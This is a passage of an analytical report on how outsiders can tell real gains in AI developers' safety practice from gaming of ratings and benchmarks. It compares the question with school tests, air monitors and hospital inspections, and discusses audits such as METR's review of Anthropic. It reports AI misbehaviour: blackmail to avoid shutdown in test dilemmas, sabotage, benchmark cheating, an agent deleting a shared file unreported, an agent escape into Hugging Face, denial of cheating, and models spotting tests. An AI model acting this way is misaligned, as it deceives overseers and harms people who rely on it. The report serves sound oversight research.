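Openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's result, though. Mistral failed five of the six domains and got a D- in the sixth. It could have published a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and answered the survey, without closing its models. Z.ai also releases open models, and it scored higher than xAI, whose main models are closed.

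There seems to be no direct evidence that any company has changed its safety practice for the sake of its FLI grade. Tegmark's remark about "internal discussions" comes closest, but he didn't name a company or describe a change.

FLI's list of easy improvements from July 2025 offers an indirect test. FLI asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their whistleblowing policies, and only Anthropic had done so by June 2026. It asked Z.ai and DeepSeek to publish safety frameworks, and neither has. It also asked xAI to improve its draft framework, and xAI published a final version in August 2025. Companies met two of these seven requests within a year. Both changes may have had other causes, since Anthropic also faced a campaign and a new law, and xAI had already written its draft.

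Meta answered the survey after FLI recommended it in the previous edition of its index, which is the clearest case of a company doing what FLI asked. But Meta had also changed its leadership, and reviewers noticed a shift in its attitude to AI risk after that. If companies are gaming FLI's index, most of them are still missing points they could easily earn.

### Why a better test score may not mean a safer model

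A test score can rise without any gain in safety, even though it looks more objective than a grade because it doesn't depend on a panel's judgement. The developer may train the model on material like the test, or report only the best of several results. The score may also rise because the model has become more capable, if the test mostly measures general ability.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) pointed out that some tests presented as safety tests measure general ability. They gave each of dozens of models a single score for general ability and checked how closely it correlated with the models' scores on safety tests. For many of the tests, the correlation was strong. A developer could therefore make its next model larger and announce the higher safety score as progress in safety. The score would have risen as reported, and the model might make fewer mistakes. But the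 developer would have done no safety work, and the model's greater ability might make it more dangerous in other ways.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made the problem of choosing the best result widely known. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the leaderboard now called Arena before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 versions were equally good, luck alone would lift the top score about two standard deviations above their true level.

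Developers can select safety results in the same way as results on Arena, which ranks models by popularity. Suppose a new model is no safer than the old one, and the developer runs 20 safety tests. By chance, about ten scores will go up. A launch report that included only those ten would appear to show steady progress.

Raising a score has since become easier. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic had its model Claude train other models, without human help, to do better on public tests for faults such as deception and flattery. Anthropic wants to speed up safety research this way, and the improvements may be real. But a developer that cared only about the scores could use the same method to try many versions of a model with little effort.

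Models can also raise their scores by cheating. NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes several cases. The testing company Scale AI found models searching the internet for test answers. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of these tests, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic wrote impossible versions of common tests, so that any success would reveal cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. A model that cheats can therefore outscore an equally capable one that doesn't.

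### When Anthropic trained its models on cases like the test

The best evidence about training for a safety test comes from Anthropic, which tried it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies a fault that Anthropic had found in its own and other companies' models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal. For example, a model might discover that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, then threaten to expose the affair. The team measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

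They first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it resisted temptation. This helped surprisingly little. Training on responses in which the model also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
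|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows have the same score, but they performed differently in a separate automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran to look for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice did best, with one twenty-eighth as much training material.

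The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial product. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. A customer who saw only the blackmail results would have thought the two models equally safe.

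Anthropic was trying to fix a dangerous fault, so this isn't evidence that it gamed the test. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect but does little to reduce it in general. The test had been useful because blackmail suggested wider problems, and after the training a model could still have those problems even if it didn't blackmail anyone.

Other broad training carried over too. The team trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Neither was about blackmail, but together they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical final safety training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents. An outsider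 therefore can't tell how a model will behave in new situations just from knowing which examples the developer used in that final stage.

The team worked for Anthropic and ran most of the experiments on its small and medium-sized models. The audit covers a limited set of faults, and the team acknowledges that Anthropic's methods can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in some untested situation. Still, a company has little reason to invent a finding that makes one of its own products look worse. Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, so even a good result on an unfamiliar test may not reflect how they behave in actual use.

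### An outside measure of cheating

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

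The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times. The table shows some of the 20 models tested. The figures for Anthropic's models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
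| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These results have two advantages over most of the evidence in FLI's index. Gray Swan chose the scenarios and ran the tests, so developers couldn't pick which results to publish. The results are also for individual models, and those for Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A buyer couldn't see that difference in the single C that FLI gave the company.

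Small differences in the score mean less because it is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's, but not the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7.

A low rate also applies only to tasks like Gray Swan's. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks earlier in the year cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. In July, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's newer models may behave better, but a few months of improvement on everyday tasks doesn't show how they would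 act in a cybersecurity test like that one.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that everyday cheating is a warning about how a model will behave in more serious situations. Anthropic research described by InternetUA gives this some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in worse ways. It is less certain that a model that doesn't cheat is free of serious problems, because a developer can remove the warning sign and leave the wider problem, as the blackmail tests showed.

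### How long can a public tracker stay informative?

The first results are probably the most informative, because developers hadn't seen the tracker and couldn't train for it. Gray Swan keeps its test items out of training data by keeping them private, so models can't memorise the answers, but a developer can still prepare for the kind of task. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write thousands of dilemmas that resembled their test, and a rival could do much the same from Gray Swan's public descriptions. Testing a closed model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, where the developer could in principle collect them.

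The test may also become too easy for the best models. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has almost no room to improve, so the benchmark can't show whether its successor is much more honest or only slightly so. It will remain useful for longer for models that cheat more often, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which could improve by 60 points.

Gray Swan can delay the decline by writing new scenarios. It already has a second version of its benchmark on hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Since September 2024 it has also run 19 public contests in which people compete for prizes by getting models to break their rules. In November's contest, between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. A developer can't easily train for an attack that nobody has invented yet. But each new set of attacks or scenarios makes scores harder to compare over time, as FLI's changing indicators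 did. Gray Swan could reduce this problem by running old models on the new scenarios, if developers still offer those models.

Nobody yet knows whether the tracker will stay informative for months or years. One way to find out would be to repeat the UK institute's hacking tasks, or others that developers haven't seen, alongside Gray Swan's scenarios. If cheating fell on those scenarios but stayed high on the other tasks, developers would probably have trained for the tracker, whether or not they meant to.

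## How can real improvement be told from gaming?

When an English hospital meets a government target, the figures don't show how it did so. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe four possibilities:

- The hospital does well at everything, including work that nobody measures.
- It does well at what the target covers and badly at the rest.
- It meets the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose.
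- It missed the target and hid this with ambiguous or invented records.

A rise in an AI developer's safety grade could have any of these explanations. Researchers who study schools, hospitals and air pollution have found ways to narrow them down, mostly by examining places and times where an organisation had little reason to look good.

### Kentucky's second set of scores

In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools largely according to how their pupils' scores changed on a new state test, KIRIS. Scores rose fast. To find out whether pupils had learned more, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared these gains with Kentucky's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country and had no consequences for the state's schools. They reported in 1998 that fourth-grade reading scores had risen sharply on KIRIS but not on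 NAEP. In mathematics, NAEP scores had risen about a quarter as much as KIRIS scores, no more than was typical of other states.

Kentucky's teachers also attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills among students, according to a survey in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996).

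Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, reports that many studies have found the same pattern elsewhere, with scores rising on the rewarded test but rising more slowly or not at all on unrewarded tests of the same subject. Neal adds that this doesn't prove scores are inflated, because two tests never cover exactly the same material. A gap between tests also doesn't show how teachers raised the scores. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that there is little evidence for the usual explanation, teaching to the test, and objects to researchers who rule out cheating.

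A measure used to check for gaming can also be flawed. Kentucky's average NAEP reading score rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but the share of pupils left out of the average also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%, according to an analysis by Lauress Wise. Many of these pupils had disabilities, and critics suspected that leaving them out had inflated the result. Education Week (1999) reported that the true gain was smaller than first announced but still clearly significant, even under the worst assumptions.

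NAEP is also too imprecise to show whether most individual states are gaming their tests. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP between 2009 and 2024. State test scores rose more than NAEP scores, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. But only about 45% of the variation in NAEP's two-year changes reflected real differences between states, and the rest was sampling error. A two-year rise in a state's own scores while its NAEP scores stay flat is therefore weak evidence of gaming. The state tests also remained informative despite the rewards attached to them, since the underlying changes on the two tests had a correlation of at least 0.74.

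When there is no second test, researchers can examine results on individual questions in the first. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, explored whether changes in the questions' relative difficulty could help show if gains are real. If pupils improve much more on a few questions than on the rest, their teachers may have coached them on those.

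### How much an audit measure should count

Suppose a developer's safety grade has risen, and an outsider thinks real improvement and gaming are equally likely explanations. The outsider then checks an unrewarded measure of the same practice. It would rise with probability 0.7 if the improvement is real and 0.2 if the developer gamed the grade. If it does rise, Bayes' rule gives the probability of real improvement:

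(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 = 78%

If it doesn't rise, the same calculation uses 0.3 and 0.8, and the probability falls to 27%. After either result, the outsider has learned a lot but would still be wrong about one time in four.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured them for AI developers. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Assumption | Probability of real improvement if the audit measure rises | If it does not |
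|---|---|---|
| As above | 78% | 27% |
| Real improvement is slow to show (0.3 instead of 0.7) | 60% | 47% |
| The developer has learned to raise the audit measure too (0.6 instead of 0.2) | 54% | 43% |
| The outsider starts out thinking gaming is four times as likely | 47% | 9% |

A second audit measure helps if it is independent of the first. Under the original assumptions, the probability of real improvement is 92% if both measures rise and 57% if only one does. If both depend on the same company documents, the second adds almost no information.

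The calculation also treats real improvement and gaming as alternatives, although an organisation can do both at once, as England's ambulance services did.

### Air quality on unmonitored days

American counties that exceed the legal limit for fine-particle pollution face costly controls. Many of the monitors that check compliance run only one day in six to save money, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to examine the air on the other five days.

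The study covers 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. On average, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution had been far below the limit.

Few other things follow a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the most likely cause. Zou checked places where nobody had a reason to game the schedule, and found no gap near monitors that ran every day or near those that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The EPA also retired 490 sites during the study, and the gap near them then disappeared.

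When a monitor was retired, pollution rose on the days it used to run and hardly changed on the others. Someone had therefore been cutting pollution on monitored days, rather than moving it to unmonitored ones. Local governments seem to have contributed by issuing public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue one on a day when monitors were running. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Each warning may have made the air cleaner for a day, but the regulator treated that day as typical of the whole six-day cycle.

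The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) followed up with data from 2014 to 2020. It found that pollution was about 9% higher on the days off at monitors that ran one day in three, and 4% higher when daily monitors were offline. Its result for monitors that ran one day in six was inconclusive. Zou had found no clear gap at either the one-in-three or the daily monitors. This disagreement makes the size of the problem less certain, though it may arise because the two studies used different years and different estimates of pollution.

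Daily monitors have no scheduled days off, so a gap in their data needs another explanation. Local agencies might switch them off when they expect bad air, or the machines might break down more often in bad conditions. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a test for the first possibility that checks whether monitors stop reporting when local governments have forecast bad air.

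The watchdog said its results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". It advised the EPA to stop sharing the schedule widely and to screen monitors regularly against other measurements, and the EPA agreed.

### Hospitals when the inspectors arrive

Surprise visits should make it harder to prepare for an inspection. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, doesn't tell them when its inspectors will come. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared how elderly patients fared when admitted during an inspection with how they fared when admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

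Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, or about one fewer death per 550 patients. At major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. The estimate of that difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.74 percentage points after adjustment.

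Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual, so they don't seem to have improved the figures by turning people away. Most other signs of safety, including preventable pressure ulcers and nonfatal cardiac arrests, did not change. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress that an inspection is "an enormous fire drill" and could easily have distracted staff and harmed patients. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* suggests that staff instead paid closer attention to their work, but nobody knows what they did differently.

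The patients who survived benefited from real changes in care, but the changes did not last. An inspector who judged a hospital by that week would overrate its usual care. A surprise visit stops an organisation from preparing in advance, but staff can still change how they work once they know they are being watched. An inspector who wants to see ordinary practice should also look at records from before the visit.

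### Response times that stop at eight minutes

The rewarded figures themselves can show signs of gaming, even without a second measure. England began rating its ambulance services from zero to three stars in 2002, and the chief executive of a zero-star service risked being fired. One of the main targets was to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Three services met it in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 did in 2004–05.

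The number of ambulance calls normally falls gradually as response times get longer. Bevan and Hood (2006) show in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that one service's records instead had a spike at the eight-minute target, followed by a sudden drop. Staff had apparently recorded slower responses as if they had met the target. An official investigation found such "corrections" in about a third of services.

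*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how investigators checked response-time records by using the pattern of calls between seven and eight minutes to predict the number in the next minute. Chance might explain a small shortfall, but if they predicted 300 calls and found only 180, that would suggest someone had changed the times. In most of the cases that looked suspicious, the actual number fell outside the range that chance would produce 95% of the time. One service had a spike at every minute, but only because staff often rounded times to the nearest minute.

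The investigators estimated that corrections had raised a service's reported performance by at most 6%, while services had improved by up to 20%, so ambulances really were arriving sooner. Wales supports this conclusion, because it had the same target but no star ratings, and its response rate stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004. Bevan helped develop the star ratings, which is a reason for some caution, but the Welsh figures don't depend on Bevan's judgement.

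This test can't detect every kind of gaming. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes. Services also decided for themselves which emergencies counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, hardly got faster, but this isn't necessarily a sign of gaming, because ambulances are supposed to reach dying patients first.

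In 2004–05, official records showed that 96% of hospital emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said the same. People may misjudge how long they waited, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. In Bristol, an eye clinic met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

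The timing of an improvement can also be a clue to whether it is real, as when companies' ESG scores jumped in the month that Sustainalytics gave a criterion more weight.

### Questions to ask about an AI developer

The table turns these methods into questions that an outsider could ask when a developer's grade goes up.

| Question | Where the method comes from | Can public evidence answer it today? |
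|---|---|---|
| Did practices that nobody rewards improve too? | Kentucky's second test | Partly, through outside tests of models |
| Did conduct change before or after the rater announced its criteria? | ESG scores | Yes for dated documents, rarely for internal practice |
| Is conduct the same when nobody is checking? | Air monitors and hospital inspections | No, because developers hold most of the records |
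| Did the new policy ever delay or alter a release? | Aviram and Krawiec's debate about whether programs change conduct | Only if the company or its staff reveal it |
| Do staff describe the same practice as the company? | The survey of Kentucky's teachers | Partly, through former staff who speak publicly |
| Does a reporting channel answer when someone tries it? | Soltes's messages to corporate hotlines | Rarely, because most developers don't publish how staff can report |

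Outsiders can get a fairly clear answer only to the question about timing, and timing often doesn't show whether a change was gaming. If a company changed its conduct before anyone announced a reward, it probably had another reason. A later change could be gaming or the improvement the rater hoped for.

A release that a company delayed on safety grounds is stronger evidence that its safety policy is serious, because delay costs money. Suppose a serious policy has a 40% chance of visibly changing a release in a given year, and a cosmetic one has a 5% chance. If an outsider starts out at 50%, seeing one such change raises the probability that the policy is serious to 89%. A year without one lowers it only to 39%, since a careful company may fix problems before they threaten the launch date.

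Former staff can describe practices that leave no public trace, but those who speak out may be unusually unhappy, and contracts may silence others. A survey of randomly chosen current staff would be better, but the developer would have to allow it.

Many recent models recognise when they are being tested, so outsiders would want to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. They would also want to know whether the developer's staff monitor the model as closely in the months after its release, when no outsiders are checking, as in the week when external evaluators visit.

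### Did Meta really improve?

Meta's FLI score rose in July 2026 while most other companies' scores fell. FLI's reviewers credited Meta with more testing and a fuller safety framework. Meta had also answered FLI's survey for the first time.

It helps to look at these changes separately, much as Koretz and McCaffrey look at individual test questions. Answering a survey takes little effort and doesn't make any model safer. A fuller framework may or may not affect what staff do. Testing is part of safety practice, so more testing is an improvement unless the tests are poor or the company ignores the results.

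The timing doesn't show why Meta ran more tests. Meta knew almost all of FLI's criteria in advance, but its leadership had also changed. The new leaders could have ordered the tests because they cared more about safety or because they cared more about the grade.

There is even less evidence on the other questions. Two Meta executives can demand more tests or safeguards before a release, but it is unclear whether either has done so. Silence from former employees means little, because FLI's reviewers found that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Meta has not published its full whistleblowing policy, so outsiders would struggle to test its reporting channel.

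Anyone can download some of Meta's older models, so an independent tester could still audit Meta by comparing them with its newest model on scenarios written after all of them were finished. Meta could not have trained any of the models for those scenarios. If the newest model behaved better, that would be evidence that the models themselves had improved, though the cause might be greater ability instead of safety work. The comparison would also reveal little about how Meta makes decisions.

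On the evidence so far, some real improvement at Meta is more likely than not, mainly because of the extra testing. None of this evidence shows that Meta set out to game the index.

### Few companies and fast-changing models

Zou could detect a gap of 1.6% because the study had 13 years of data from more than a thousand sites. FLI grades only nine companies. If an audit measure were equally likely to rise or fall at each company, it would still rise at seven or more of the nine by chance about 9% of the time. xAI's score of 49% on a test with a limit of 50% looks suspicious, but researchers can't look for a cluster of scores near a cut-off when each company releases only a few models.

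Models also change much faster than schools. Fourth-graders in one year have roughly the same abilities as those in the next, but a new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor could not. A developer could therefore improve its safeguards and still get the same score on a safety test because its new model is more dangerous.

Audit measures can lag behind real improvement for reasons other than gaming. If a developer starts handling complaints better, for example, staff may complain more at first, much as compliance training can encourage reports.

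Companies also have a reason to game an audit measure once they know about it and outsiders start to rely on it. Education Week (2008) explains that teachers can inflate scores only if they can predict something about the coming test. Changing the questions makes this harder, but it also makes progress harder to measure. Neal points out that test designers can't compare one year with the next unless they know how hard some of the questions are. So designers often repeat a fifth or more of the previous year's questions, and teachers can drill pupils on them. Auditors of AI models face the same choice between reusing questions and writing new ones.

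Auditors can also lose their independence. In China, private companies run air monitoring stations for cities. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* finds a drop in air pollution around the time a city signs other contracts with the company that runs its monitors. External evaluators of AI face similar pressure when they need a developer's permission to test its next model.

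## Which indicators are hardest to game?

A reviewer who needs a developer's permission may hesitate to criticise it, but the review is still harder to fake than a policy the developer writes itself. Four properties make an indicator hard to game:

- **Someone else produces it.** IIHS crashes the car instead of asking the carmaker how it would do.
- **Faking it costs about as much as doing the work.** A carmaker can't cheaply imitate a car that has no exhaust.
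- **Outsiders can check it.** Anyone can rerun a public test on a model they can download.
- **The company can't foresee its timing or content.** A factory that doesn't know which days the air monitor runs has to keep its emissions down every day.

No indicator of AI safety fully has all four. The entries below are judgements, not measurements.

| Indicator | Someone else produces it | Costly to fake | Outsiders can check it | Hard to foresee | Remaining weakness |
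|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No | No | The text only | No | The company can promise what is easy to keep |
| Count of safety staff | No | Partly | Rarely | No | The company can relabel existing staff |
| FLI grade | Yes, largely from company documents | Partly | Partly | Partly | Better documents can raise it |
| Public safety test | Partly | No | Yes | No | The developer can train for it |
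| Private, changing test | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly | Outsiders have to trust the tester |
| Review with inside access | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | The company controls access and redactions |
| Incident report | Partly | No, because silence is cheap | If there is an outside victim | Mostly | Nobody may report the incident |
| Anonymous staff survey | Yes, if an outsider runs it | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Staff may protect the company |
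| Whistleblower's account | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Such accounts are rare |
| Release delayed for safety | No | Yes | Partly | No | The company may give a false reason for the delay |

The effort and money needed to fake a good result probably matter most. Carmakers knew exactly how IIHS would run its small-overlap test, and they still had to strengthen the driver's side to pass it.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

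From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 times or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

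Inside access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic sounded less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

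The choice of words mattered because, under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling in the speed of AI progress counts as one sign of a highly capable model. Figures just short of such a threshold, like xAI's 49% on a test with a limit of 50%, should be checked more closely. But the public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, and Anthropic itself gave METR the document that revealed the difference. There is good evidence that the public statement left out relevant doubt, but the evidence that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone is weak.

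Readers of METR's own findings face a similar problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

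The published evidence is less conclusive than the headline estimate suggests. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR also relied on non-public evidence, so readers have to trust its judgement about how much that evidence adds.

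A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy wouldn't let the public check the estimate, but it would let a second reader, whom Anthropic didn't choose, see whether the redactions go beyond trade secrets.

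Anthropic also limited what METR could examine. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny notes that METR hadn't reached any conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding. Still, a similar check at OpenAI might have settled the dispute over whether it gave its Superalignment team the chips it had promised. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

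### Can METR afford to criticise Anthropic?

METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and they too have given it access and free use of models. One member of the team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

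So far, criticism doesn't seem to have reduced METR's access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the team has six members, with company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. However, the right to publish is less useful if the company can remove most of the evidence first.

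Inside access also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer would catch a dishonest company, because a company that chooses which documents to share can leave out the most damaging one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR considered the review a step forward but warned that its methods at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

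Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that scientists have no settled methods for measuring the risk. If evaluators published only a verdict, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was careful or too friendly to the company. Anthropic's worry that publishing evidence could help competitors is reasonable, particularly if faster AI progress is itself dangerous. But Anthropic decides which evidence to withhold for this reason, so someone independent should review its redactions.

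### Who decides what outside testers publish?

Most outside testing before a release is much shorter than METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers how long their longest continuous outside test lasted. The two durations it received were both "more than two weeks", on a scale that went up to more than five weeks. Z.ai had commissioned no outside testing of dangerous capabilities.

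OpenAI and Meta let at least one tester use a version of the model without filters or training to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind turned off the filters relevant to each tester's field. This access matters because a tester who gets only refusals learns how well the safeguards work that day, but not what the model could do if someone got around them.

The developers kept more control over publication:

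- **OpenAI** requires its approval before testers publish results from the period before release. It has the final say on what goes into its own safety report.
- **Anthropic** lets testers publish after it has reviewed their findings and possibly redacted them. It also publishes its own summary.
- **Google DeepMind** publishes its own high-level summary and has the final say on it.

None of the three had promised in advance to publish an independent report without redactions. A company that controls publication isn't always hiding something. OpenAI told FLI that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. It also said that METR had published its own account after OpenAI's review and did not think the redactions had substantively changed its conclusions. But a customer who reads only the developer's summary can't tell whether the tester would have written the same thing.

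A tester that hopes for another contract also has some reason to be lenient, even if the company pays in full for a bad report. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says that the money never depends on their conclusions. OpenAI said that METR and the American and British government institutes had no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. For three other testers, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, it ruled out only governance ties.

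### How much assurance does an audit give?

"Independently tested" can describe a two-week trial or a long investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance to distinguish them. The higher the level, the more confident auditors are in their conclusions. The table compares the first two levels.

| | Limited assurance (level 1) | Moderate assurance (level 2) |
|---|---|---|
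| Duration | Typically a few weeks | At least months |
| Subject | One AI system | One or more systems and the company's wider practices |
| Access to models | Several versions, through the developer's interface | Deeper access, including the ability to remove safeguards |
| Records | A limited amount of non-public information | Unredacted safety arguments, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates computing power |
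| People | Not specified | Interviews with staff across several functions |

The tests in FLI's survey are closest to level 1. METR's assessment of Anthropic roughly matched level 2 in duration and interviews, but it lacked the check on how Anthropic divided its computing power, and METR did not use the unreleased models. Labels like these would show readers how much work went into a verdict. A developer could also game them, for instance by buying the cheapest audit for every model and advertising all its models as audited.

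An audit is also only as good as the standard it checks against. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against the framework it wrote for California's law, because the framework requires so little. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is starting to build a system for such audits, but Gallagher thinks these audits will need substantive standards written by someone other than the companies. In American accounting, a nonprofit board writes the rules, and a federal regulator oversees the board.

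Auditors can already establish simple facts, such as whether a test took place before the release, who approved the launch and whether anyone objected. Falsifying those records would be riskier for a company than writing a vague policy, because several employees would know. But an auditor can't certify that a model is controllable if nobody knows how to measure controllability. Cotra's doubts about the science therefore support the policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, in opposing detailed legal standards. Ball argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to choose good ones.

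### Evidence from incidents and staff

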